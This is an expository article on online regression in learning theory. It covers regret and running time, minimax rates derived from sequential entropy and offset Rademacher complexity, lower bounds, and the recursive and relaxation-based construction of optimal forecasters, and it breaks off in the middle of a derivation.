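# Optimal regret and running time in online regression

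## The prediction game, regret and running time

Online regression is a problem in machine learning and statistics in which a forecaster predicts a sequence of real numbers one at a time and learns each true value before predicting the next. For example, a utility might forecast each day's electricity demand from the weather report and read the meters in the evening. Online regression makes no assumption about how the data arise, whereas ordinary regression usually does. The forecaster aims for a total error not much larger than that of the best function in a fixed set, such as all linear functions of the weather variables, whatever the data turn out to be. The statistician Dean Foster began this line of work in 1991, and for two decades almost all of it concerned linear functions, as Rakhlin and Sridharan (2014) recount in *Online Nonparametric Regression*.

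The two quantities that matter are the extra error the forecaster cannot avoid and the computing it needs to keep the extra error that low. For many sets of functions, the smallest possible extra error is known exactly or nearly so, but the forecaster that attains it would take longer than the age of the universe to make a single prediction.

### The protocol

The game lasts n rounds. Round t goes as follows:

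1. The forecaster receives an input x_t, for instance a list of temperature and wind readings.
2. It announces a prediction ŷ_t.
3. The outcome y_t, a number in [-B, B], arrives, and the forecaster pays the square loss (ŷ_t − y_t)².

Formally, a forecaster is a rule that turns the past pairs (x_1, y_1), ..., (x_{t−1}, y_{t−1}) and the current input x_t into a number. Its rivals are the members of the comparison class F. Each function f in F would have predicted f(x_t) in round t, so once the game is over anyone can compute what f would have paid. Regret is the difference between the forecaster's bill and the smallest of these:

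regret = Σ_t (ŷ_t − y_t)² − min over f in F of Σ_t (f(x_t) − y_t)²

The minimum is taken after all n outcomes are known, so the forecaster, which must predict round by round, is compared with a predictor chosen in hindsight.

Small regret is useful only if some function in F predicts well, which favours a large class. But regret grows with the class, because the learner is compared with the best function in hindsight, and a larger class can contain a better one. Rakhlin and Sridharan (2015), in *Online Nonparametric Regression with General Loss Functions*, compare this tension to the bias-variance trade-off in statistics.

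### Why a guarantee for every sequence

Low regret on every sequence is a useful requirement even though data are rarely chosen to make a forecaster fail, because many data streams follow no law that anyone can write down. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, give the example of data that depend on the learner's own earlier choices. A system that recommends articles records clicks only on the articles it recommended, so its data are not independent draws from a fixed distribution.

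The demand also costs less than one would think, because a guarantee for every sequence yields one for independent random data. The conversion uses averaging. Freeze the forecaster just before round t and let f̂_t be the function that maps any input x to the prediction the frozen forecaster would make. After n rounds, predict on new data with the average f̄ = (f̂_1 + ... + f̂_n)/n. Suppose now that all pairs (x_t, y_t) are independent draws from one distribution. Square loss is convex, so the loss of f̄ on a new pair is at most the average of the losses of the f̂_t. Each f̂_t depends only on rounds before t, so its expected loss on a new pair equals its expected loss in round t. And the best function in hindsight fits the n observed pairs at least as well as the function in F with the smallest expected loss. Put together, these facts give

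expected loss of f̄ − smallest expected loss in F ≤ (expected regret)/n

so that regret growing more slowly than n means learning. For a finite class the result even beats the obvious method. Picking the function that best fits the sample can have an excess loss of order 1/√n when the true regression function lies outside F, whereas the averaged forecaster keeps it at order (log N)/n for a class of N functions. There is a computational price, though: the user must in general store and evaluate n frozen functions.

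### Minimax regret

How small can regret be? The answer is the value of a game between the forecaster and an opponent who chooses the inputs and outcomes. Write sup for the opponent's best choice and inf for the forecaster's. The minimax regret is

V_n = sup over x_1, inf over ŷ_1, sup over y_1, ..., sup over x_n, inf over ŷ_n, sup over y_n of the regret

The operations follow the order of play. The forecaster sees x_t but not y_t when choosing ŷ_t, and the opponent chooses y_t knowing ŷ_t. An upper bound on V_n means that some forecaster has at most that much regret on every sequence. A lower bound means that every forecaster has at least that much regret on some sequence.

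For example, suppose B = 1, F contains only the two constant functions −1 and +1, and there is a single round. If the forecaster predicts 0, the worst outcomes are −1 and +1. In either case its loss is 1 and one of the two functions has zero loss, so the regret is 1. Any other prediction is more than 1 away from one of these outcomes and has larger regret if that outcome occurs. Hence V_1 = 1.

For larger classes, the value depends on how richly the functions in F can vary, and for a finite class of N functions it is at most a constant times B² log N. The definition of V_n puts no limit on computation, so the infimum includes rules that no machine could carry out. Rakhlin and Sridharan's 2014 paper derives a forecaster with the optimal rates from the analysis of V_n, but describes it as "not generally computationally feasible".

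### Proper and improper forecasters

The optimal prediction in the tiny example was 0, but neither function in F ever predicts 0. A forecaster is proper if in each round it predicts with a member of F, chosen before the outcome arrives, and improper if it may predict in other ways. Improper forecasters can use any strategy available to proper ones, so their minimax regret is never larger. *Smoothed Online Learning is as Easy as Statistical Learning* (2022) formally states this comparison for a related game.

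Regret can depend heavily on whether the forecaster randomises and whether it must be proper. In the one-round game, a proper forecaster must predict −1 or +1, and if the opponent answers with the opposite number, the regret is 4. If the forecaster tosses a coin and the opponent cannot see the result, the expected regret is 2. Over n rounds, the opponent can play y_t = −ŷ_t against any deterministic proper forecaster, whose total loss is then 4n. The losses of the two constant functions also sum to 4n, so the better one loses at most 2n, and the regret is at least 2n. This happens to the natural rule of predicting with whichever function has fit best so far, if it breaks ties towards −1 and the outcomes alternate +1, −1, +1, and so on. Randomisation reduces the expected regret to order √n, but no lower, because the opponent can also randomise. An improper forecaster that predicts a weighted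 average of the two functions keeps its regret below a constant for every n.

Foster and Rakhlin attribute the difference to whether the predictions or their losses are averaged. The average of several predictions has a smaller square loss than the average of their losses, because the loss is curved. A forecaster that picks one function at random does not get this reduction. For the same reason, randomizing does not help an improper forecaster under square loss, since predicting the mean is at least as good.

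How much extra regret a forecaster incurs by staying proper depends on the problem. In online classification, *Optimal Randomized Proper Online Learning* (2026) reports that for some classes even a deterministic proper learner incurs none. In logistic regression, where the forecaster predicts probabilities, *Logistic Regression* (2018) gives an improper forecaster whose regret grows only logarithmically in n, in a regime where proper ones must suffer regret of order √n. Someone who wants a single linear formula to publish or inspect may still have reason to accept the higher regret.

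### What "efficient" can mean

A forecaster is efficient if its running time per round is polynomial in the natural size of the problem. This definition is imprecise because it doesn't specify what the natural size is.

Suppose first that F is a list of N experts, such as forty weather services. The forecaster has to read N predictions in each round, so time linear in N is the best possible. Exponential weights, which gives each expert a weight that shrinks with its past loss, runs in that time with regret of order log N. But often the experts are not listed explicitly. Hazan and Koren (2015), in *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning*, mention the paths through a graph and the subsets of a set, where a short description stands for exponentially many experts. Time linear in N is then impractical, and a reasonable goal is time polynomial in log N, or in the size of the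 graph.

For linear functions of d variables, the natural size is d, because d numbers describe any function in the class even though the class is infinite. For richer classes there may be no such number, so one has to specify which quantity the running time may grow with. The forecaster for functions of limited smoothness in *Minimax Adaptive Online Nonparametric Regression over Besov Spaces* (Liautaud, Gaillard and Wintenberger, 2025) shows why. In its basic form, its time per round grows only logarithmically with n, but it grows as S^d with the dimension d, where S measures the smoothness of the forecaster's building blocks. This is practical for three variables but infeasible for fifty unless S = 1.

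Hazan and Koren also count the total time until the average regret per round drops below a target ε. In their setting the forecaster follows one expert per round, and standard weighting methods need total time of order N/ε². They also allow an optimisation oracle, a subroutine that returns the best expert for given data in one unit of time. With this oracle, a forecaster with average regret of order N^(1/4)/√n after n rounds reaches the target in total time of order √N/ε², up to logarithmic factors. Its average regret is worse than that of the standard methods for any given number of rounds, but it reaches the target sooner because each round takes so little time.

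Counting oracle calls leaves out the time it takes to run the oracle. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives two contrasting examples. For linear models, the oracle is ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights), which runs quickly. For neural networks, it is gradient descent on a nonconvex loss, which often works but has no worst-case guarantee. Whether a method that is efficient given an oracle is also efficient in practice therefore depends on the oracle.

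### Ten variables, ten thousand rounds

Regret and running time conflict even in a small problem. Suppose the functions are linear in d = 10 variables, with each weight between 0 and 1, and the game lasts n = 10,000 rounds. Let B = 1, and let each input coordinate be at most 1/10 in absolute value, so that all predictions lie in [-1, 1].

An easy way to get low regret is to replace the continuous class with a finite one by laying a grid of spacing 1/n over the weights and treating each grid point as an expert. Rounding the best weights to the nearest grid point moves each of them by at most 1/20,000. That shifts every prediction by at most 1/20,000 and every loss by at most 1/5,000, so rounding adds at most 2 to the total loss over the whole game. The regret against the best weights is therefore at most 2 more than the regret against the best grid point.

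The grid has about 10,000^10 = 10^40 points. Regret depends on the natural logarithm of that number, about 92. Up to a modest constant factor, the forecaster therefore loses to the best linear function by about 92 units over 10,000 rounds. That is less than 0.01 per round, which is excellent for prediction.

Running time depends on the number of experts itself. A machine that updated 10^18 weights per second would need 10^22 seconds for one round, roughly 300 trillion years. Total square loss is flat near its minimum, so a coarser grid with a spacing of 1/100 would also be fine enough, but it would still leave about 10^20 experts. Worse, the number of experts is exponential in the dimension d, so doubling d squares the number but only doubles its logarithm.

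Linear functions have enough structure to avoid the grid. The Vovk-Azoury-Warmuth forecaster, a variant of ridge regression, achieves regret of the same order while working with a 10-by-10 matrix. No one has found a similar shortcut for other classes, and one may not exist.

### Online regression as a subroutine

Online regression matters beyond forecasting tasks such as predicting electricity demand because it is also a component of methods that learn to make decisions. In a contextual bandit problem, for example, a learner sees a context (such as a user's profile), chooses one of K actions (such as which article to show), and observes only the loss of that action. Because it doesn't see the losses of the other actions, it must sometimes try actions that look inferior.

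Foster and Rakhlin (2020), in *Beyond UCB*, reduce this problem to online regression. Their algorithm, SquareCB, uses any online forecaster to predict the loss of each action. It then draws an action at random, giving each apparently inferior action a probability that falls as the gap between its predicted loss and the lowest one widens. The observed loss goes back to the forecaster as the next outcome. Assume that the true expected loss, as a function of context and action, belongs to F, and let R be the forecaster's regret bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's loss then exceeds that of the best policy by at most

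4√(K n R) + 8√(K n log(2/δ))

When a true function in F gives the expected outcome, the forecaster's expected square loss in a round exceeds that function's by the squared distance between their predictions. Low regret therefore means accurate estimates, which lead SquareCB to take few bad actions. The regret guarantee must hold for adaptively chosen data because SquareCB's early actions affect its later ones.

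The choice of regression method determines both the regret and the speed of SquareCB, which takes about K times as long per round as the forecaster inside it and uses K times the memory. With the Vovk-Azoury-Warmuth forecaster, R is of order d log(n/d). With online gradient descent, which only makes a small change to the weights after each round, R is of order √n regardless of the dimension, and the time per round is linear in d.

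Foster and Rakhlin's monograph lists SquareCB as part of Vowpal Wabbit, the engine behind Microsoft's Azure Personalizer, and of Meta's Pearl library, with documented uses of the algorithm or its sampling rule at Uber, Adyen and Expedia. Zhu (2023), in *Interactive Machine Learning*, uses regression oracles to handle action sets so large that a factor of K would be impractical. The idea also extends to reinforcement learning, where an action changes the learner's next situation. *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (2021) gives a general recipe for turning estimation methods into decision-making ones. In *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient* (2022), Foster, Golowich and colleagues use this recipe with a modified form of estimation to derive regret bounds for reinforcement learning.

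Decision makers do not always need online regression. *Bypassing the Monster* (Simchi-Levi and Xu, 2020) shows that if the contexts are independent draws from a fixed distribution, ordinary regression on stored data is enough for optimal regret, with only about log n calls to the regression routine. Simchi-Levi and Xu took this approach partly because efficient and optimal online forecasters "are only known for specific function classes", far fewer than for ordinary regression. Their result does not cover contexts that drift or react to the learner, where the shortage of efficient online forecasters is still a problem.

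## The smallest regret any forecaster can guarantee

Anyone designing a forecaster needs to know how fast the minimax regret V_n grows for the class at hand, because that is the rate to aim for. The definition of V_n nests 3n choices, and for most classes nobody can evaluate it directly. Rakhlin and Sridharan showed in 2014 that the rate can be found from a single measurement of the class, its sequential entropy. A short calculation converts the growth of the entropy at finer and finer accuracy into the growth rate of the regret. From here on, the functions in F take values in [-1, 1].

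### Input trees

The opponent may choose x_t after seeing the earlier outcomes, so we represent its choices with a binary tree instead of a fixed list of inputs. The root holds the first input, and each node's two children hold the next input after the sign +1 and after the sign −1. A path is a sequence of signs ε = (ε_1, ..., ε_n). The input on that path in round t, written x_t(ε), depends only on the first t − 1 signs.

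Here is a tree of depth three with inputs between 0 and 1. The root is 1/2, followed by 1/4 after +1 and 3/4 after −1. The bottom row, from left to right, is 1/8, 3/8, 5/8, 7/8. The tree has seven inputs, and each path contains three of them.

Let F be the threshold functions, where f_θ(x) is +1 if x is at least θ and −1 otherwise. These functions produce only four patterns of values on a fixed list of three inputs, but they can match all eight paths on the tree. For example, the path +1, −1, +1 meets 1/2, 1/4 and 3/8, and any θ between 1/4 and 3/8 gives those signs. An opponent can therefore choose each outcome by tossing a fair coin and follow the matching branch down the tree. The forecaster's expected loss is then at least 1 per round whatever it predicts, while some threshold function has no loss. The same argument works for any n with a deeper tree, so the regret is at least n.

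Thresholds are among the easiest classes to learn from independent random data, so a measure of size based only on fixed lists of inputs gives the wrong answer in the online setting. Thresholds have VC dimension one but infinite Littlestone dimension (Shao and Tao, 2026, *A Sharp Dynamic Haussler Lemma*). The VC dimension is the largest number of fixed inputs on which a class produces every sign pattern, and the Littlestone dimension is the corresponding depth for trees. Functions of bounded variation also have infinite complexity on trees, yet the regret is about √n when the forecaster knows the inputs in advance (*Transductive and Learning-Augmented Online Regression*, 2025).

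### Sequential covers and sequential entropy

A prediction tree has numbers at its nodes in place of inputs. A set V of prediction trees is a β-cover of F on the input tree x if for every f in F and every path ε, some v in V satisfies

(1/n) Σ_t (f(x_t(ε)) − v_t(ε))² ≤ β²

The choice of v may change with the path, which can greatly reduce the number of trees needed. Take four functions on the tree above, each equal to 1 at a different input in the bottom row and 0 everywhere else. A path meets only one bottom input, so along any path each function takes the values 0, 0, 0 or 0, 0, 1. Two prediction trees therefore cover the class perfectly, one with zeros everywhere and one with ones in the bottom row and zeros elsewhere. At depth n the class has 2^(n−1) functions, and two trees still suffice.

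The sequential entropy of F at scale β is the logarithm of the size of the smallest β-cover, maximized over input trees. For N experts, it is at most log N at every scale. For a class whose functions depend smoothly on d bounded parameters, it is about d log(1/β), since each parameter needs a grid of spacing roughly β.

The entropy of larger classes grows like a power β^(−p). Functions on the interval [0, 1] with slope at most 1 have p = 1, because we can describe one within β by cutting the interval into about 1/β pieces and recording whether the function goes up, goes down or stays level on each piece. With m variables the number of pieces is about β^(−m), so p = m. Smoother functions have smaller p.

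### From the game to random signs

The link between entropy and regret takes three steps, which Rakhlin and Sridharan carry out from the last round backwards.

Start with round n. The forecaster picks ŷ_n and then the opponent picks y_n. Let the opponent pick a probability distribution for y_n instead, which changes nothing, because a random choice does no better than the best fixed one. The expected loss is convex in ŷ_n and linear in the distribution, so the minimax theorem of game theory applies, and the value of the game stays the same if the opponent has to announce the distribution first. Against a known distribution the best prediction under square loss is the mean, μ_n. The same argument for rounds n − 1, n − 2 and so on turns V_n into a game in which only the opponent moves. In each round it picks an input and a distribution with mean μ_t, nature draws y_t, and at the end the payoff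 is

max over f in F of Σ_t [(μ_t − y_t)² − (f(x_t) − y_t)²]

The next step is algebra. For each round,

(μ_t − y_t)² − (f(x_t) − y_t)² = 2(y_t − μ_t)(f(x_t) − μ_t) − (f(x_t) − μ_t)²

The factor y_t − μ_t is noise with mean zero. A function gains if its value happens to lie on the same side of μ_t as y_t, and it loses its squared distance from μ_t.

Random signs then replace the noise. Let y'_t be an independent second draw from the distribution of y_t, and write y_t − y'_t in place of y_t − μ_t. The expected payoff can only rise, because a maximum of linear functions is convex. The difference y_t − y'_t is as likely to be positive as negative at any given size, so multiplying it by a fair random sign ε_t makes no difference to its distribution. Its size is at most 2B, and by convexity again the worst case is 2B exactly. This gives the bound

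V_n ≤ max over x, μ of E max over f in F of Σ_t [4B ε_t (f(x_t(ε)) − μ_t(ε)) − (f(x_t(ε)) − μ_t(ε))²]

where E is the average over the signs, x ranges over input trees and μ over trees with values in [-B, B]. The right-hand side is the offset Rademacher complexity of F. ("Rademacher" is the usual name for fair random signs, and the offset is the squared term.) Trees appear because, once only signs are random, the opponent's choice in round t can depend on nothing but the signs before it.

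The upper bound is close to tight, because the same expression with B in place of 4B is a lower bound on V_n. The exact formula for V_n reduces to this lower bound when the opponent plays y_t = μ_t + (B/2)ε_t, with μ_t between −B/2 and B/2.

### Why square loss beats √n

Without the squared term, the expression is the sequential Rademacher complexity, which determines the regret for absolute loss |ŷ_t − y_t| to within a factor of two. *Majorizing Measures, Sequential Complexities, and Online Learning* (2021) characterises its worst case up to constants for classes that are not too complex. The complexity is at least of order √n whenever F contains two different functions, because a sum of n random signs is typically about √n in size, and one of the two functions will give a larger value because of it.

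The penalty removes this effect. Suppose a function stays at a constant distance w from μ. Lucky signs can add about 4Bw√n to its advantage, but the penalty subtracts w²n. The difference is largest at w = 2B/√n, where it equals 4B² for every n. The penalty outweighs any plausible gain from luck when the function is far from μ, and there is little to gain when it is very near.

For N experts the same balance gives the logarithm. For any λ > 0, the maximum over F is at most (1/λ) log Σ_f exp(λ S_f), where S_f is the sum for the function f. Averaging over the sign in a round where f lies at distance w from μ multiplies the exponential by at most

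exp(8λ²B²w² − λw²)

With λ = 1/(8B²), the exponent is zero in every round, so the bound is 8B² log N for any number of rounds n. Without the penalty, λ has to shrink as n grows, and the bound becomes √(n log N).

Losses with weaker curvature fall in between. Rakhlin and Sridharan (2015) study the loss |ŷ_t − y_t|^q with q > 2, which is flatter than square loss near its minimum. For p < 2, they bound the regret by about n^(1 − q/(2(q − 1) + p)). With p = 1 and n = 10,000, this power of n is about 22 for square loss (q = 2) and 52 for q = 4, and it approaches √n = 100 as q grows.

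### The critical scale

An infinite class has no log N, so the argument for experts needs a cover. Choose a scale γ and treat the trees in a γ-cover as if they were experts. Each function then differs from its nearest tree by about γ, and the fluctuations of that remainder also need a bound. The technique for this is chaining: approximate the remainder at scale γ/2, then what is left at γ/4, and so on down to a smallest scale ρ. A correction of size δ, chosen from a cover with entropy H(δ), contributes about δ√(n H(δ)). Up to constants,

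V_n ≤ B² H(γ) + B [ρn + √n ∫ from ρ to γ of √H(δ) dδ]

The first term contains no n because the penalty offsets the fluctuations there. Below γ, the proof drops the penalty, so nothing offsets the fluctuations. The best γ, which Rakhlin and Sridharan call the critical scale, balances the first term against the contribution from below γ.

If H(β) = β^(−p) with p below 2, the integral is about γ^(1−p/2) and the lower limit ρ hardly matters. Setting γ^(−p) equal to √n γ^(1−p/2) gives γ = n^(−1/(p+2)) and a regret of n^(p/(p+2)). For one-variable functions with slope at most 1, p = 1, so with n = 10,000 the critical scale γ is about 0.046 and the two equal terms are each about 22.

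If p is above 2, the finest corrections, at the lower end of the integral, contribute the most regret. The best choice of ρ balances ρn against √n ρ^(1−p/2), which gives ρ = n^(−1/p) and regret n^(1−1/p), while γ can be any constant. At deviations of size ρ, the gain from fitting the signs can be ρn = n^(1−1/p), and the penalty of ρ²n = n^(1−2/p) is negligible by comparison. The curvature of the loss therefore stops helping, and a forecaster that replaces the square loss with its tangent line in each round can attain the same rate. Rakhlin and Sridharan wrote in 2015 that a geometric explanation of this change at p = 2 was still missing.

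The table leaves out constants that depend on B and p.

| Comparison class | Sequential entropy at scale β | Critical scale γ | Regret, square loss | Regret, absolute loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N experts | at most log N | 0 | log N | √(n log N) |
| d parameters | d log(1/β) | n^(−1/2) | d log n | √(dn) |
| p below 2 | β^(−p) | n^(−1/(p+2)) | n^(p/(p+2)) | √n |
| p = 2 | β^(−2) | n^(−1/4) | √n log n | √n log n |
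| p above 2 | β^(−p) | a constant | n^(1−1/p) | n^(1−1/p) |

For functions of bounded slope in three variables, the smallest regret a forecaster can guarantee over n rounds grows as n^(2/3), which is about 464 for 10,000 rounds. In ten variables it grows as n^(9/10), which is nearly 4,000 for the same number of rounds. That is an average regret of about 0.4 per round, so the guarantee is close to useless.

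The d log n entry depends on the entropy assumption, which for linear functions means that the weights and inputs are bounded. Chen and Yu (2026), in *Agnostic Smoothed Online Regression with Adversarial Responses*, study linear predictors without fixed bounds of this kind. Their opponent is weaker than the one here because it must draw each input from a distribution whose density is at most C times that of a fixed distribution. Even so, the minimax regret is of order √n when d is at least 2 and C exceeds 1. It is logarithmic only when d = 1 or when the inputs are independent (C = 1).

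All these rates are for the worst sequence. Regret can be much lower if the best function in F has a small total loss L*. Rakhlin and Sridharan prove a bound of order √(L* log n) + log n for every p below 2, using a slightly stricter notion of cover. At p = 1 this improves on n^(1/3) only if L* is well below n^(2/3), which means some function in F must fit almost perfectly.

### The cost of a fixed net

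Before sequential entropy, the standard approach to a rich class was the one that worked for linear functions in the ten-variable example: replace F by a finite net and treat its members as experts. Vladimir Vovk, whose work on large function classes partly prompted the 2014 paper, analysed this method. The net must contain, for every f in F, a function within η of f at every possible input. If the logarithm of the size of the net grows as η^(−p), the total regret is about

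nη + η^(−p)

which is smallest near η = n^(−1/(p+1)) and gives regret of order n^(p/(p+1)). With p = 1 and n = 10,000 the best spacing is 0.01 and the leading power is 100, against 22 for the optimal rate.

The loss comes from the term nη, which counts the full rounding error in every round, as if all the errors pointed the wrong way. Chaining counts the errors only to the extent that they can line up with random signs, and most of them cancel. For a class with d parameters the difference disappears, because a much finer net adds only a constant factor to the logarithm. Above p = 2 the difference remains but is smaller. At p = 3, the powers are 1,000 without chaining and 464 with it.

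Another weakness of a net is that it must be accurate at every input in the space, which no finite net can be for some classes. A sequential cover only has to be accurate at the n inputs along a path, so a finite one always exists.

### Lower bounds

The proof that no forecaster can do better uses a tree on which functions in F can match every sequence of signs by a clear margin. F β-shatters an input tree if there is a tree s of numbers such that, for every path, some f in F lies at least β/2 above s_t wherever the sign is +1 and at least β/2 below it wherever the sign is −1. The sequential fat-shattering dimension, fat_β, is the greatest depth of a tree that F β-shatters. It is at least the sequential entropy at scale β divided by log(2en/β), so a class with large entropy must shatter a deep tree.

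A simple example shows that regret of order log N is unavoidable for some classes of N experts. Let F contain all N = 2^m ways of assigning −1 or +1 to m inputs, show each input once and toss a coin for each outcome. The forecaster's expected loss is at least m = log₂ N, while some function in F matches every outcome and has no loss. For d parameters, Rakhlin and Sridharan cite a class with regret of at least order d log n. Both bounds concern particular classes, and other classes of the same size may allow smaller regret.

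For p ≥ 2, every class of bounded functions whose entropy grows at least as fast as β^(−p) has regret of at least n^(1−1/p), up to logarithmic factors. The proof uses a game whose number of rounds, n, equals the depth of the shattered tree, fat_β, and whose outcomes are s_t ± 2. In each round, the function that follows the signs gains 4|f − s_t| and loses (f − s_t)², which is at most 2|f − s_t| because both f and s_t lie in [-1, 1]. Its net gain is at least β per round, or nβ in total. If fat_β is β^(−p), then β = n^(−1/p) and the total is at least n^(1−1/p).

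Below p = 2 the shattered tree is too shallow for this, so the opponent stays at each node for a block of k = n/fat_β rounds and lets the majority of the signs decide where to go next. A function at distance β/2 from s gains about β√k per block and incurs a penalty of kβ²/4, and the best choice of β gives n^(p/(p+2)). But shattering only ensures that the functions are *at least* β/2 away, and if they are much further, the penalty over k rounds cancels the gain. In 2014, Rakhlin and Sridharan solved this by enlarging the class with functions at exactly the right distance. They therefore proved, for p up to 2, that every class of bounded functions has a slightly modified version, with the same growth of entropy, whose regret is at least n^(p/(p+2)) up to logarithmic factors. Their theorem does not settle whether the original class is as hard.

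*A Gapped Scale-Sensitive Dimension and Lower Bounds for Offset Rademacher Complexity* (Jia, Polyanskiy and Rakhlin, 2025) removes the modification by changing the definition of shattering. Each node of the tree carries two target values a clear gap apart, and for every path some function must come close to the chosen target at every node. This approximately determines how far each such function is from the centre, which controls the penalty. The new dimension can be smaller than the old one. For example, if there is a single input and F contains every constant in [-1, 1], the old dimension is at least about log₂(1/β), because s_t can keep halving the interval, while the new one is 1. The new dimension still bounds the entropy up to a logarithmic factor, so every bounded class with entropy of at least order β^(−p), measured by the largest error along a path, has regret of at least n^(p/(p+2))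 up to logarithmic factors.

The outcomes in these proofs range more widely than the functions do, over [-2, 2] in the 2025 result and up to 4 in absolute value in the bound for large p. Jia and colleagues know of no general technique that avoids this mismatch.

Some natural classes lie close to the threshold. For a class arising from ReLU neural networks, *Online Realizable Regression and Applications for ReLU Networks* (2026) bounds the sequential fat-shattering dimension at scale α by a constant times k²/α², up to a logarithmic factor, where k is a parameter of the class. This corresponds to p = 2, where the rate is √n up to logarithmic factors and the curvature of the loss gives almost no advantage.

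Shao and Tao recently sharpened the entropy estimates too. The older bound on the size of a cover, (2en/β) raised to the power fat_β, grows with n. They replace it with (C/β²) raised to the power fat_{β/32}, where C is a constant, so the bound no longer depends on n. This answers a question that Rakhlin, Sridharan and Ambuj Tewari posed in 2015. Shao and Tao's cover is also a single finite family of prediction rules that works for every input sequence, though they do not address how to construct the rules efficiently. The critical scale β is itself a power of n, so 1/β² still contributes a factor of order log n to the entropy, and the powers of n in the table do not change.

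### A forecaster that exists but is not in hand

The upper bounds prove that a forecaster with these rates exists, but they do not supply a usable rule. The proof swaps the order of play, so that the opponent first announces a distribution and the forecaster predicts its mean. In the real game, the forecaster has no announced distribution to use. The minimax theorem shows that the two games have equal value, but it does not show how to compute a prediction in the real game.

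Recovering that number requires computing, in each round, how much regret the remaining rounds can still produce for every possible outcome. The formulas above express this regret as a maximum over trees. A tree of depth n has 2^n − 1 nodes, which for 10,000 rounds is a number with more than 3,000 digits.

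## What it costs to run the optimal forecaster

The optimal prediction depends on the conditional value, the minimax value of the remaining game once some rounds have been played. For a very short game with few possible inputs, a computer can find this value by working backwards from the last round.

### Working backwards

Write h_t for the history (x_1, y_1), ..., (x_t, y_t). When the game is over, only the comparison with F is left, so

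V(h_n) = − min over f in F of Σ_t (f(x_t) − y_t)²

Each earlier value follows from the next one:

V(h_{t−1}) = sup over x_t, inf over ŷ_t, sup over y_t of [(ŷ_t − y_t)² + V(h_t)]

where h_t is h_{t−1} with the new pair added. With no history, this gives the minimax regret V_n. The forecaster's own past losses do not appear, because no later prediction can change them. The optimal ŷ_t attains the infimum. Rakhlin, Shamir and Sridharan (2012), in *Relax and Localize*, describe this choice as one that weighs the present loss against the worst-case future.

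Under square loss, that choice requires only two conditional values. In the last round, (ŷ_n − y_n)² − (f(x_n) − y_n)² is linear in y_n for each f, because the squares of y_n cancel. A maximum of linear functions is convex, so the worst outcome is either −B or +B, and the same property carries back to every earlier round. Raising ŷ_t helps if the outcome is +B and hurts if it is −B. The best prediction makes the two cases equally bad:

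ŷ_t = [V(h_{t−1}, x_t, +B) − V(h_{t−1}, x_t, −B)] / (4B)

If the functions in F stay within [-B, B], so does this number.

As an example, take B = 1, the two constant functions −1 and +1, and three rounds. A constant loses 4 whenever the outcome has the opposite sign, so the final value is 0 if all three outcomes agree and −4 otherwise. Now step back a round:

- If the first two outcomes were both +1, the third prediction is (0 + 4)/4 = 1 and the conditional value is 0.
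- If they differed, the third prediction is 0 and the conditional value is 1 − 4 = −3.

After a single outcome of +1, the second prediction is therefore (0 + 3)/4 = 3/4, and the conditional value is 1/16. By symmetry, the first prediction is 0, so V_3 = 1 + 1/16 = 17/16. This forecaster's regret is 17/16 on every sequence of outcomes ±1. Following the function that has fit best so far would mean predicting +1 in the second round, which could lead to a regret of 2.

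### Counting the paths

The recursion has to evaluate every way the game could continue. With 10 possible inputs and two outcomes, each round has 20 continuations, so a game of 20 rounds has 20^20 paths, or about 10^26. A machine that checked a billion paths per second would need more than three billion years.

Some of this work is redundant. The final comparison ignores the order of the data, so two histories with the same pairs in a different order have the same conditional value. Merging them leaves about 7 × 10^10 final positions, which a large computer could handle. But with 200 rounds, the merged count is about 10^27. Ten possible inputs is also very few. If an input is a list of temperature and wind readings, the number is practically unlimited.

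In some problems a mathematical argument can replace the search. *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?* (Daga and Ramu, 2026) studies a simpler game in which the outcomes are 0 or 1, some function in F fits them all, and the learner is scored by its number of mistakes. Daga and Ramu used exhaustive search to check a conjectured formula for binary sequences with a limited number of switches between 0 and 1. With up to seven switches, the search covered sequences of at most 15 points. For intervals on a line of m points, they proved an exact formula for the value of the game and found an optimal learner that takes time of order log m per round. A simpler learner waits for the first positive example and then runs a binary search for each endpoint. In the worst case, it makes at most one more mistake than the optimum.

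### The generic forecaster

Most classes have no such formula. Rakhlin and Sridharan therefore replace the conditional value with an upper bound, a substitution known as a relaxation. Their bound is a version of the offset Rademacher complexity that takes the history into account:

U(h_t) = max over x, μ of E max over f in F of { Σ_{j>t} [4B ε_j (f(x_j(ε)) − μ_j(ε)) − (f(x_j(ε)) − μ_j(ε))²] − Σ_{s≤t} (f(x_s) − y_s)² }

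Past rounds enter through the actual losses of f. Future rounds enter through random signs ε along a tree of inputs x and a tree of means μ. The forecaster uses the same two-point formula as before, with U in place of V:

ŷ_t = [U(h_{t−1}, x_t, +B) − U(h_{t−1}, x_t, −B)] / (4B)

The regret guarantee follows from an inequality that holds in every round, whatever x_t and y_t are:

(ŷ_t − y_t)² + U(h_t) ≤ U(h_{t−1})

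The proof applies the argument that bounded V_n to round t alone. Round t then has the same form as the future rounds, so the result is at most U(h_{t−1}). Adding up the n inequalities shows that the forecaster's total loss plus U(h_n) is at most the initial value of U. Since U(h_n) is minus the loss of the best function, the regret is at most that initial value, which is the offset Rademacher complexity of F. Every upper bound derived from sequential entropy therefore applies to this forecaster.

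The forecaster's regret has the optimal rate, but not necessarily the optimal constants. In the one-round game with the two constant functions, the initial value of U is 3, while the minimax regret is 1. Rakhlin and Sridharan extended the method in 2015 to other convex losses with bounded slope.

The new formula does not make brute force any faster. Each future round still branches over inputs and signs, and now also over means. The advantage is that the formula removes the forecaster's moves from future rounds. Three operations replace the alternating minima and maxima: finding the best fit within F, averaging over future signs, and taking the worst case over trees.

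### Least squares on invented data

The best fit is the innermost operation. Because ε² = 1, completing the square in each future round gives

4Bε(f − μ) − (f − μ)² = 4B² − (f − μ − 2Bε)²

The last term is the square loss of f on an invented outcome μ + 2Bε. The maximum over f is therefore a constant minus the solution of a least-squares problem, in which F has to fit t real data points and n − t invented ones:

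U(h_t) = 4B²(n − t) − min over x, μ of E min over f in F of [Σ_{s≤t} (f(x_s) − y_s)² + Σ_{j>t} (f(x_j(ε)) − μ_j(ε) − 2Bε_j)²]

The worst future is thus the one whose random outcomes F can fit most closely.

The constant 4B²(n − t) cancels in the prediction. Let L₊ be the smallest value of the expected fitting error when today's outcome is set to +B, and L₋ the smallest value when it is set to −B. Then

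ŷ_t = (L₋ − L₊) / (4B)

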